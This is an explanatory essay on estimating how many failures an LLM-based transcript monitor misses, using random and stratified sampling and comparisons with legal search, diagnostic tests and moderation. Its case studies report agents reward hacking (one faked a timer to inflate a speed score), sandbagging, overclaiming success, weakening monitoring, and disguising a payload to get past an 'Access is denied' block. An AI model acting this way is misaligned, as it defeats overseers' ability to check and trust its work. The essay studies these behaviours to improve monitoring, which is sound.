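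In their example, the validation set was 25% of the data, and they list the right size as an open question. A fixed percentage doesn't seem right, because the width of the interval depends on the number of failures in the set. A quarter of the invented archive contains about 50 failures, which gives an interval of roughly 12 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the prevalence were 0.2%, the same quarter would contain 5. One researcher labelled the example set, and the scores were close to perfect. While reviewing the results, the team noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same validation set again. The new definition was probably better, but testing it properly would require transcripts that weren't used to develop it.

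Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *ABCD-LINK*, labelled about a tenth of their data exhaustively to measure true recall. They were looking for links between sentences in two documents, such as a peer reviewer's criticism and the sentence in the paper it refers to. A search program and a language model suggested links, and people accepted or rejected them. They point out that recall can't be measured from these judgements, because nobody looked at the pairs that neither the program nor the model had suggested. One of the researchers therefore picked sentences at random and searched the whole of the other document for every link, until there were 102 links for peer reviews and 80 for news articles.

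The search program and language model together found 59% of the links in the reviews and 77% of those in the news. The exhaustive labels also changed which method looked best. In the main study, people accepted 78% of the review links that both the search program alone and the combined system suggested, the highest rate of any group. But those links made up only 26% of all the links in the reviews. Choosing a method by acceptance rate would have meant picking one with less than half the recall of the combined system.

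These figures have the same weaknesses as any small inventory. With around 100 links, they are uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, and a second person might have found different links. Finding the links also took much less time than finding failures in the archive would, because links are common. The review links took about 11 hours, or 6 minutes each. At 2% prevalence and half an hour per transcript, a single reader would need an average of 25 hours to find each failure.

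### What human readers miss

The calculations so far assume that readers find every failure, but readers miss some. Of the 21 failures that Huang and colleagues' two readers added, each reader found 13 on average, or 62%. The true rate may be lower, because there may be failures that neither reader found. But a model had already missed these 21, so they were probably harder to find than most. The missed and disputed cases mainly involved evidence far apart in the transcript, repeated signs of one underlying error, and steps that could be either an error or a normal part of dividing up the task.

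Results for other kinds of documents are no better. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts. One marked 176 passages and the other 154, but the overlap between their lists, measured by the F1 score (1 for identical lists, 0 for no overlap), was only 0.20 to 0.34, depending on how the researchers scored a match. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), researchers checked 100 human labels describing how research papers had collected their data. Although the labels had already passed quality control, 26% were wrong, often because the labellers had overlooked details. The researchers used a language model's output to find these errors, so the 26% figure is also uncertain.

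Annotators agree less on longer transcripts. In *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators each identified the step responsible for each failed run. Their agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa, was 0.91 on customer-service transcripts averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding transcripts averaging 120. All three gave different labels in about 8% of the coding transcripts. A separate sample of 50 failed runs averaged 7.6 errors per run, so a reader who stops after finding one convincing error will miss most of them.

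Readers can also lack the knowledge to recognise a failure. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found that even for ordinary chatbot conversations, a thorough review of one transcript can require extensive research. Fatigue can also make readers miss failures, since at 2% prevalence they go through 49 clean transcripts for every one with a failure. An owner can measure this effect by slipping transcripts with known failures into each reader's pile. A reader who finds 24 out of 30 is probably missing about a fifth of similar failures elsewhere.

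The effect on the detector's measured recall depends on which failures the readers miss. Suppose they find 16 of the 20 failures in the sample. If their misses are unrelated to the detector's, they will list 12 of the 15 failures it caught and 4 of the 5 it missed, and the measured recall is still 75%. But failures that are hard for people to spot are often hard for models too. If the readers list all 15 that the detector caught and only 1 of the 5 it missed, the measured recall is 94%.

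When the owner compares the finished inventory with the flags, some flags will turn out to be real failures that both readers missed. The owner should keep these separate and calculate recall from the blind list, because adding only failures that the detector caught inflates recall. In the 12-out-of-16 case, adding the 3 failures that only the detector found would raise recall from 75% to 79% (15 of 19), while the failure that everyone missed would stay off the list.

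### Failures that leave no sign in the transcript

Even a perfect reader would miss some failures. Adeniji and colleagues planted faulty calculator results, which anyone can spot by redoing the sum. But in their second task, on chemistry, a database sometimes returned an energy that was off by 0.5% to 3%, and a reader who sees only that number has no reason to doubt it.

Which failures are invisible to readers also depends on the records they get. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* points out that many failures leave no trace in the agent's final report, which may describe a method the agent never ran or a result its code doesn't produce. The experts found such failures because they also had the logs and the code. For each kind of failure in the codebook, the owner should therefore write down which record would reveal it and check that the readers have that record before they start.

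## Why a collection of known failures gives a misleading recall

An owner who can't pay for 1,000 hours of reading often already has a list of failures. Customers complained about some of them, an engineer found others by searching for words like "error", a few runs had scores that looked too good, and an older detector flagged the rest. The share of these transcripts that a new detector flags is a misleading measure of its recall.

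That figure is the detector's recall on failures that somebody noticed, and each way of noticing failures misses some. Customers have no reason to complain about mistakes in their favor, as in the kettle transcript, where the agent refunds $90 to a customer who paid $40. A keyword search finds only the failures where somebody used the keyword. An odd score reveals a failure only if the failure changed the score. Failures found by an older detector are probably the worst test, because two language models with similar instructions tend to overlook the same things.

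### How the bias arises

Suppose that 80 of the archive's 200 failures are conspicuous. The customer gets no refund at all, for instance, and writes back angrily. The other 120 are quiet, like the kettle refund. The detector flags 76 of the conspicuous failures (95%) and 74 of the quiet ones (62%), which makes 150 of 200, or 75%. The recall that the owner reports depends on which failures are in the collection:

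| What the collection contains | Conspicuous | Quiet | Flagged | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the conspicuous failures, no quiet ones | 40 | 0 | 38 | 95% |
| Half of the conspicuous failures, 1 in 20 quiet ones | 40 | 6 | about 42 | 91% |
| 1 in 5 of each | 16 | 24 | 30 | 75% |

In the first row, the 95% confidence interval is 83% to 99%, which excludes the true recall. Collecting more complaints would narrow the interval but not correct the bias.

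For any collection,

recall on the collection = Σ(n × c × r) / Σ(n × c)

The sums run over the kinds of failure. For each kind, n is the number of failures in the archive, c is the chance that one of them enters the collection, and r is the share that the detector flags. The second row, for example, is (80 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 120 × 0.05 × 0.62) / (80 × 0.5 + 120 × 0.05), or 91%. If c is the same for every kind, it cancels and the formula gives the true recall.

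Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this condition "selected completely at random". They worked on a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. Every protein in it belongs there, but a protein outside it may simply be one that nobody has added yet, just as a transcript outside the collection may still contain a failure. In their notation, the condition is

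p(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = p(s = 1 | y = 1)

Here x is everything about the transcript, y = 1 means the transcript contains a failure, and s = 1 means it is in the collection. In words, a failure's chance of entering the collection doesn't depend on what the transcript looks like.

A skewed collection of known failures would still give an accurate recall estimate if the detector flagged quiet failures as often as conspicuous ones. The estimate is too high when the detector is better at flagging the failures that people notice. This is usually likely, since an error message or an angry reply helps a model spot a failure as much as it helps a person. The estimate can also be too low. For example, a collection of incidents that the current detector missed would give a recall near zero.

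Elkan and Noto also use the condition to estimate how many items are missing from a list. They train a classifier to tell listed items from unlisted ones, then average its scores on the listed items. If the listing was random, this average estimates the share of all true members that are on the list. On artificial data where they had listed a random 20% of the members, the estimate was 19.3%.

The method underestimates the total number of failures when the collection consists of 40 conspicuous ones. A good classifier would learn to recognise conspicuous failures and give each a score of about 50%, because half of them are on the list. The estimated total would be 40 / 0.5 = 80, which leaves out all 120 quiet failures. The owner would notice this mistake because the staff have confirmed 150 failures among the flags, but an owner with fewer confirmed failures might not notice it.

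In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) consider random selection a very strong assumption and propose a weaker one, under which the chance of selection may depend on known attributes. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) says that most positive and unlabeled data has a selection bias, for instance toward examples that are easier to obtain or more obvious.

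If the owner knew how likely each kind of failure was to get into the collection, they could correct the estimate by weighting the failures. In the table's second row, each conspicuous failure would count twice and each quiet one 20 times, which brings the estimate back to 75%. But to learn that 1 in 20 quiet failures gets into the collection, the owner would need to know how many quiet failures there are, and they don't. The corrected estimate would also be unstable, because it would change by 10 percentage points if the detector flagged one more or one fewer quiet failure. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of failure that never gets into the collection.

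The failures that researchers have already noticed often shape the detector as well as the test. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions, the researchers based the detector's first instructions on misbehaviour they had seen while reading sessions. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, rewrote them after checking cases flagged as severe, and had a second model argue against each severe flag. They also compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. They mainly wanted to avoid false alarms, which is sensible when publishing accusations, but challenging flags can't uncover missed cases. The detector found severe attempts to weaken review or monitoring in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overclaiming of success in 1.8%, though the true rates may well be higher. At the detected rates, 100 random sessions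 would contain about two severe cases of each, too few to learn much about how many the detector misses.

### MALT, a collection of cheating agents

In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR had started using language models to look for behaviour that could distort its test results, and it had no labelled transcripts for checking whether they worked. MALT has four parts:

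| Part | Transcripts | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 | Yes |
| Runs in which METR instructed a model to misbehave | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | No |

The natural runs have 103 labels for reward hacking, which here means trying to get around the task's constraints or ignoring them. In one case, an agent had to make a training script run faster and submitted a link to the untrained model instead. Some runs have two labels, so there are 98 reward-hacking runs, 44 of them by OpenAI's o3. METR found reward hacking by looking at anomalous scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify some transcripts. People then reviewed each case. The first two methods could easily have missed an agent that cheated without getting an unusual score or using such words.

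METR also looked for natural sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no examples of most kinds, including the most severe. We can't tell from a collection of known cases whether there were no such examples or they are just hard to notice.

METR's detectors read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated for context, and give a score from 0 to 10. METR compared them at a false-positive rate of 5%, roughly the share of runs that its staff have time to review. At that rate, the best detectors flagged 87% of the reward-hacking runs and 78% of the sandbagging runs. (The second figure rests mainly on runs in which METR told the model to misbehave, which is a different kind of test.)

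With 98 runs, sampling error alone makes the 87% uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The larger problem is that the 98 runs include only reward hacking that METR's searches could find. The benign runs were also selected differently, and 988 of the 1,014 come from Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. Transcripts from these two models include the model's reasoning, but o3's do not. As a result, 53 of the 98 reward-hacking runs have no logged reasoning, compared with 2 of the 1,014 benign runs. A rule that flagged every transcript without reasoning would have a recall of 54% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, without using any information about what the agent did. There is no sign that METR's detectors exploited this difference, but it shows that a test can easily overstate a detector's accuracy when the failures and the clean runs come from different sources.

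A search for failures can miss many of them. METR presumes that 8,229 unreviewed runs are benign, but expects 6% of those labels, or about 490, to be wrong. METR doesn't explain the calculation, but 6% is also the share of reviewed runs by the two Claude models (65 of 1,053) that are labelled with some behaviour, such as reward hacking, giving up early or hardcoding answers. If the estimate comes from those runs, it covers all the labelled behaviours, and only 27 of the 65 runs are reward hacking. At a rate of 27 in 1,053, the unreviewed runs would contain about 210 cases of reward hacking, twice as many as METR's collection.

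That number is very rough, because only 4 of the unreviewed runs come from these Claude models and many of the others come from older models that may have cheated less. Still, nobody knows how many of the unnoticed cases a detector would flag, because METR calculated its results on reviewed runs only. MALT comes closest to a complete list of failures for the two Claude models, since people reviewed nearly all of their runs. Recall on their 27 reward-hacking runs would be less biased than the 87%, though it would have a wide confidence interval.

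Some detectors missed even the conspicuous cases. One agent that had to speed up a program replaced the clock used for scoring so that elapsed time would look a thousand times shorter. A comment in its code mentioned the faster clock and the scoring script. A detector based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its detectors also missed a few obvious cases that staff had found by other means.

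METR acknowledges most of these limits. It warns that the natural examples are few and lack variety, that biased sampling makes the label counts useless as base rates, and that detectors may do worse on agents that are better at hiding. It considers a good score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for catching real risks. It also put little effort into tuning its prompts, so the same models could probably do better. Researchers have since rerun MALT with newer models, and the selection of the 98 runs affects those scores too.

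### A detector that flagged everything employees reported

In March 2026, OpenAI described a detector that reads the transcripts of its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the detector runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. OpenAI said the detector had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

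This is good evidence that OpenAI learned of more incidents with the detector than it would have from employee reports alone, and that the detector missed none of the incidents employees reported. It is not good evidence of high recall, because the extra incidents show that the reports were incomplete, which makes them a poor list to measure recall against. Tarre also doesn't say how many reports there were, and catching 5 out of 5 would be much weaker evidence than catching 500 out of 500.

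How the known failures were selected matters even more than how many there are. Suppose customers complained about 10 transcripts in the invented archive, all of them conspicuous failures. The detector would have a 58% chance of flagging all 10, even though it misses a quarter of the archive's failures. If the 10 were drawn at random from all 200 failures, the chance would be about 5%. A perfect score on random failures would therefore be fairly strong evidence that recall is above 75%, but a detector with exactly 75% recall would probably get a perfect score on the complaints.

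One of OpenAI's incidents suggests that employees are likely to miss failures that don't show in the finished work. An agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked like a problem. It later switched to an approach that respected the restriction, so an employee who looked only at the result would probably never have learned of the earlier attempts.

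According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often its detector misses failures in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. OpenAI also found that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. This is reassuring only to the extent that the detector would recognise such behaviour, and employee reports can't show whether it would if employees never reported a case.

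### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

Searchers of legal documents have made the same mistake, and *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured it. The paper studied STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a corporate lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later revealed that the lawsuit concerned the construction of the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system, with $237 million at stake.

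Two of the defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they were satisfied that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents, which they considered the minimum for defending the case. They had to confirm in writing that they were satisfied. The researchers measured recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods.

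For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have required too much reading. The researchers instead drew random samples from documents that had narrowly failed to match a search, such as those containing only three of the four terms it required. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that they came from the researchers' samples rather than from their own searches.

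On average, the lawyers had found 20% of the relevant documents. The true figure was probably lower, because the researchers counted misses only in the parts of the collection they sampled, and thought they might have found less than half of the missed documents. Precision averaged 79%, so most of the documents the lawyers read were relevant, but they could not see the ones they had missed.

The missed documents used different words from the searches. For a request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with some names, but many relevant documents used "event", "situation" or "difficulty" instead. People who were critical tended to write "accident", while those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". A keyword search was therefore likely to miss some of the most important documents. The same could happen with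 METR's keywords, since an agent that wants to hide its cheating has good reason to avoid the word "hack".

Blair blames part of the illusion on what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance", in which people who find plenty of material think that little remains hidden. He adds that evaluators have a similar problem, because a half-hearted search for misses produces a high recall figure. IBM had claimed that its internal studies showed 80% to 90% recall. Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

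Gerard Salton, another researcher in the field, repeated the 20% figure without disputing it, but considered the system's performance typical of existing text search (Salton, 1986). By Blair's account, he even regarded it as highly effective. If the performance was typical, the lawyers' expectations were unusually high, but they still overestimated recall by just as much.

Someone who measures an LLM-based detector against known failures is in the same position as the lawyers. The lawyers knew the case thoroughly and judged relevance consistently, but they were still wrong about recall by a factor of almost four because they had only seen what their searches returned. The 20% figure itself doesn't apply to these detectors, because a language model reads the whole transcript and can recognise "unfortunate situation" as a reference to an accident.

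### What known failures are good for

Known failures make a good regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something. Suppose the detector flags 42 of the 46 known failures in the archive, and after a change to its prompt it flags only 30. The engineers should undo the change or find out what went wrong, even if the 46 are unrepresentative. But if the number rises to 46, they can't conclude that recall across the whole archive has risen, because 40 of the 46 are conspicuous and the new prompt may do worse on quiet failures outside the 46.

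A collection of conspicuous failures can also show that a detector misses too much. A detector that flags only half of them is unlikely to do better on less conspicuous ones, so the owner can reject it without reading a random sample. Even one miss can be useful, as the o4-mini detector's failure to detect the altered clock gives METR a specific weakness to fix, whatever the detector's overall recall.

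The owner should record how each failure was found and report the detector's results separately for complaints, keyword searches and other sources. Large differences between sources suggest that the way failures are found affects the score. The owner can also compare the collection with the confirmed flags. Quiet failures make up 49% of the confirmed flags in the archive (74 of 150) but only 13% of the collection (6 of 46). This comparison understates the collection's shortage of quiet failures, because the detector misses more of them than of other failures. They make up 60% of all failures in the archive.

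## Estimating missed failures by sampling what was not flagged

A random sample avoids this bias, and the archive's owner can draw it from just the 9,700 unflagged transcripts. The staff have already read the 300 flagged transcripts and confirmed 150 failures, so the only unknown is how many failures the detector missed among the unflagged ones.

### The calculation

Suppose the staff read *n* randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find *k* failures. Then *k/n* estimates the failure rate among all the unflagged transcripts, and multiplying it by their number estimates the missed failures:

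estimated recall = confirmed flags / (confirmed flags + (*k* / *n*) × number unflagged)

If reviewers read 500 of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts and find 3 failures, the rate is 0.6%, or about 58 missed failures in total. Estimated recall is then 150 / (150 + 58), or 72%. True recall is 75%, so this sample is fairly lucky. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 500 is 0.12% to 1.74%, or 12 to 169 missed failures. That puts recall between 47% and 93%.

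That is no better than reading the same number of transcripts drawn at random from the whole archive. The staff have read 800, including the flagged ones. A random 800 would contain about 16 failures, 12 of them flagged, and the exact interval for 12 out of 16 is 48% to 93%. The method saves work only because somebody had to read the flagged transcripts anyway.

If there are too many flags to read, the owner can sample them too and estimate the number of confirmed flags the same way. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, derived this more general version for document searches. He found that drawing about 20% of the items to read from those flagged and 80% from the rest gave close to the narrowest interval for recall in the cases he tried. This split makes precision harder to measure.

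### The same problem in law and medicine

Lawyers call this an elusion test. Before a lawsuit, each side has to search its own files for relevant documents, and usually uses software to exclude some from human review. ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, describes the test as a random sample of the excluded documents. The elusion rate is the share of excluded documents that are relevant, which was 0.6% in the staff's sample.

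When failures are rare, a detector can have a low elusion rate and still have low recall. The true elusion rate in the archive is about 0.5%, but a detector that flagged nothing would have a rate of only 2%, because only 2% of the transcripts contain a failure. Assessing recall requires converting the elusion rate into a number of missed failures and comparing that with the number found.

People also trust samples that are too small because they confuse the two rates. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion with a 2% margin of error, and people in legal work became oddly fixated on that number as a result. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that the margin for recall is several times larger, so a sample of about this size may reveal that a search failed badly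 but can't guarantee that it succeeded. In the archive, for example, if the staff read 2,399 unflagged transcripts, their recall estimate would still be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. Patients with a positive result often get a biopsy or some other definitive check, while most patients with a negative result don't. If researchers calculate the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from the checked patients only, it comes out too high, because most of the missed cases are among the unchecked. *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) corrects for this error, called verification bias, by taking the disease rate among checked patients with each test result and applying it to everyone with that result.

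The staff's figures show how large the bias can be. They read 800 transcripts and found 153 failures, of which the detector had flagged 150. It had also flagged 150 of the 647 transcripts without failures. Without correcting for the sampling, these counts give a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 23%. Scaling the 500 sampled transcripts up to all 9,700 unflagged ones changes the estimates to 72% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate.

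The correction assumes that among patients with the same test result, and the same recorded characteristics if the researchers use those too, whether a patient was checked did not depend on whether they were ill. A random draw guarantees this. The assumption would not hold if the staff had picked the 500 transcripts because customers complained about them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) that the same bias arises when people use a language model's stated confidence to decide which of its answers to check.

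### Why the interval is so wide

As with a sample of the whole archive, the width of the interval depends mainly on how many failures the staff find. With about 50 missed failures in 9,700 transcripts, a sample of 500 contains two or three, and chance makes a big difference to such a small number. The table shows what the staff could find if the detector missed exactly 50:

| Failures found in 500 | Chance of this result | Estimated missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
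|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0 | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 1 | 19% | 19 | 89% | 58% to 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 39 | 79% | 52% to 97% |
| 3 | 22% | 58 | 72% | 47% to 93% |
| 4 | 14% | 78 | 66% | 43% to 88% |
| 5 | 7% | 97 | 61% | 40% to 83% |

Each failure found in the sample adds 19 to the estimate of missed failures. The staff should therefore have a second person confirm every failure they find, since wrongly counting one could lower the recall estimate by 10 points.

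The first row is the most dangerous, because an estimated recall of 100% looks like a triumph. The rule of three gives a more honest figure. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contain failures, the chance of finding none in *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after finding nothing in 500 transcripts, the staff can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/500, or 0.6%. That allows up to 58 missed failures and gives a recall of at least 72%. (The table's lower limit of 68% is for a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% at each end.)

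Webber notes that people who test their own system have a perverse incentive to draw a small sample, since this reduces the risk of finding a miss. With 100 transcripts instead of 500, the staff would have a 60% chance of finding no failures and reporting perfect recall. The rule of three would then give a lower bound on recall of only 34%, which is a good reason to insist on seeing the bound along with the estimate.

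The estimate is also slightly too high on average, because a sample with too few misses raises it more than a sample with too many lowers it. In the archive, estimates from many samples of 500 would average about 77%, compared with a true recall of 75%. In an example from Webber that sampled only 100 documents from each pile, the estimates averaged 31%, compared with a true recall of 25%.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) gives the number of items people must label in a simple random sample to measure a rate to within a fifth of its value. It takes 865 labels if the rate is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1%, and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. By the paper's formula, measuring the rate of missed failures in the archive would require labeling about 18,500 transcripts, nearly twice as many as there are. If the estimate only has to apply to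 these 9,700 transcripts, about 6,400 labels would be enough. That would narrow the estimate to between 40 and 60 missed failures, or a recall of 71% to 79%.

### Reading more where the detector was unsure

Many detectors return a score as well as a verdict. An unflagged transcript that scored just below the threshold is more likely to contain a failure than one that scored near zero, so the staff can divide the unflagged transcripts into strata by score and draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose 1,000 unflagged transcripts have middling scores and contain 40 of the 50 missed failures, while the other 8,700 have low scores and contain the remaining 10.

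If the staff read 250 transcripts from each stratum, they will find about 10 failures in the middling stratum and most likely none in the low one. They can then estimate that the middling stratum contains between 19 and 72 missed failures. The low stratum is more uncertain, even though it has the fewest failures. If they find none there, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 3/250, or 1.2%, which is about 104 missed failures in 8,700 transcripts. Because of this uncertainty, they could only claim a recall of at least 150 / (150 + 40 + 104), or 51%, even if they knew that the middling stratum contained exactly 40 missed failures.

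To combine the strata, the staff scale up each one separately and add the results:

estimated missed failures = Σ (*N* × *k* / *n*)

For each stratum, *N* is the number of transcripts in it, *n* the number the staff read and *k* the number of failures they found. With 10 failures in the middling sample and none in the low one, this gives 1,000 × 10/250 + 8,700 × 0/250, or 40 missed failures, and a recall of 79%. Without the weights, 10 failures in 500 transcripts would give a rate of 2%, or 194 missed failures, because the staff deliberately oversampled the worse stratum.

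The weights also make the estimated recall sensitive to finding a single failure. The low sample has about a 22% chance of containing exactly one failure, which would count as 35 failures and lower the estimate from 79% to 67%.

### How to divide the reading

For a fixed amount of reading, Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the estimate by making the sample from each stratum proportional to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of transcripts in the stratum and *p* is its failure rate. A stratum gets more reading if it is larger or if its failure rate is closer to 50%, because a stratum where nearly all transcripts fail or nearly all pass can be estimated from fewer of them. In the archive, this product is 196 for the middling stratum and 295 for the low stratum, so 500 transcripts should be split about 200 to 300.

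| How the staff choose 500 transcripts | Middling | Low | Standard error of the missed-failure count |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 9,700 | about 52 | about 448 | 30 |
| Equal numbers from each stratum | 250 | 250 | 21 |
| Neyman allocation | 200 | 300 | 21 |

The standard error is roughly how far a typical estimate is from the truth. Stratification reduces it from 30 to 21, and a simple random sample would have to be about twice as large to achieve the same. Stratification also helps when the staff can read more transcripts. To measure recall to within 5 percentage points, they would need to read about 5,000 unflagged transcripts chosen at random. With stratification they would still need to read about 2,500: all 1,000 middling ones and about 1,500 low ones.

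Neyman allocation depends on each stratum's failure rate, which the owner doesn't know beforehand. Wei and colleagues estimate the rates from a pilot sample of each stratum, then use those estimates to divide the remaining reading. They add one imaginary failure and one imaginary clean item to each pilot sample, so that a stratum where the pilot found no failures still gets some of the reading.

In the archive, a pilot of 50 transcripts per stratum would probably find two failures in the middling stratum and none in the low one. With the imaginary items added, the low stratum's rate is estimated at 1.9% instead of the true 0.1%, and the formula assigns it 84% of the reading rather than 60%. The standard error would be about 25, which preserves much of the gain. Reading too much of the low stratum also seems a better mistake than reading too little, since the staff would otherwise know so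 little about it.

Pilot results affect how many more transcripts the staff read, so simply pooling them with the later results can bias the estimate. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the failures found in the pilot as they are and using only the second sample to estimate the rest of the stratum.

### Giving each transcript its own chance

In importance sampling, the owner gives each transcript its own chance of selection instead of sorting transcripts into a few strata. Transcripts more likely to contain a failure get a higher chance. Each failure the staff find then counts as 1 divided by its transcript's chance of selection. Under the 200–300 split, for example, each middling transcript has a 20% chance and each low one a 3.4% chance, so a failure in a middling transcript counts as 5 and a failure in a low one counts as 29.

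The owner has to set a minimum chance of selection for every transcript. If a transcript with a 1 in 1,000 chance is selected and contains a failure, that failure counts as 1,000 failures, and the estimated recall drops to about 13%. Giving some transcripts no chance is worse, because the estimate can never include their failures. Webber adds that intervals are harder to calculate for this kind of sampling, and that it works no better when nobody finds a failure in the sample. A few strata are probably enough for most owners.

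### Calculating the interval for several strata

With one sample, the owner can convert the exact interval for the failure rate into an interval for recall. With several strata, the owner has to combine several uncertain rates, and the usual bell-curve formula does this badly. If nobody finds a failure in the unflagged samples, the formula gives an interval of zero to zero for the missed failures. In simulations modelled on legal searches, Webber found that the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one entry in a 2009 competition between search systems, the formula gave an upper limit of 107% for recall.

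Webber recommends calculating the interval by simulation instead. For each stratum, the number of transcripts read and the number of failures found give a probability distribution for the total number of failures (a beta-binomial with both starting parameters set to 0.5). The simulation draws a random total for every stratum from these distributions, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. When Webber tested the method on simulated data, the intervals contained the true recall about 95% of the time. For the competition entry, the interval was 45% to 93%.

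For the archive, this method gives a recall of roughly 54% to 85% with 10 failures in the middling sample and none in the low one. For the simple sample with 3 failures in 500, it gives roughly 50% to 89%. Stratification narrows the range, but by less than the standard errors suggest, because the low stratum could still hold many failures.

### A test on online comments

The most detailed test of stratification for this purpose comes from content moderation, where platforms want to know how many abusive posts they failed to delete. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall, because the share of correct decisions can be high even for a useless system. They built a filter that deletes comments containing any of ten keywords. Nearly 95%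 of its decisions were correct, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments.

The researchers used CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites, each rated by at least 10 people. About 100,000 of the 1.7 million comments were toxic. Since the labels already existed, the researchers could hide them, reveal only those in a sample, and check the resulting estimate against the full set. Of the comments the filter didn't delete, 4.1% were toxic. The researchers aimed to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value, which would put recall between 29% and 38%.

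To form the strata, they trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on about 11,000 other comments, roughly half of them toxic, and had it score each remaining comment for toxicity. They divided the comments into eight equal-sized groups by score, labelled a pilot of 50 from each and allocated the rest by the pilot results. The number of labels depended on the design:

| Design | Labels needed |
|---|---|
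| Simple random sample | 2,247 |
| Strata from a basic word-counting model | about 1,242 |
| Strata from RoBERTa | about 940 |
| Best possible strata and allocation from RoBERTa's scores | 353 |

The RoBERTa design needed 58% fewer labels than simple random sampling. The design in the last row can't be used in practice, because choosing its strata requires the true labels. Some of the other designs did no better than simple random sampling. For instance, designs with many strata used up their labels on pilot samples.

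This test is easier than the archive for two reasons. The missed comments were about eight times as common as the archive's missed failures, so every stratified sample contained plenty of them. RoBERTa was also trained on thousands of labelled toxic comments of the same kind, whereas an owner without a list of failures has little to train on.

The researchers then tried the method on real moderation, using December 2022 comments from six Reddit communities to estimate what share of personal attacks the moderators had removed. They trained RoBERTa on attacks from a seventh community and labelled 400 comments from each of the six. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. They calculated that stratification would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, depending on the community, which is less than in the first test.

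These recall figures are upper limits. The researchers couldn't read the removed comments, so they counted every removal as a personal attack. This probably explains much of the 84%, since r/legaladvice moderators also remove many off-topic comments. The count also includes removals by human moderators, while the law concerns only automated systems.

The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the paper gives a recall of 81% to 86%. But the community's attack rate of 1.5% corresponds to six attacks among the 400 labelled comments, and the exact interval for 6 in 400 would give a recall of 70% to 93%. Stratification can narrow this interval somewhat, but not to the published width. The paper estimates that measuring this attack rate to within a fifth would take 5,027 labels, yet the interval it reports from 400 labels is narrower than that. Anyone using the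 method should check the interval as well as the estimate.

### What the labels establish and what the sampling adds

Choi and colleagues, who published in October 2026, distinguish what the labels establish on their own from what random sampling adds. After reading 500 unflagged transcripts and finding 3 failures, the staff know for certain only about those 500. The other 9,200 could all be clean or all contain failures. The labels alone therefore establish only that the detector missed between 3 and 9,203 failures, which puts recall anywhere between 2% and 98%. The staff can narrow this range to 47% to 93% only because they chose the 500 at random. If they had chosen them in some other way, they could strictly claim only the wider range, however carefully they had read.

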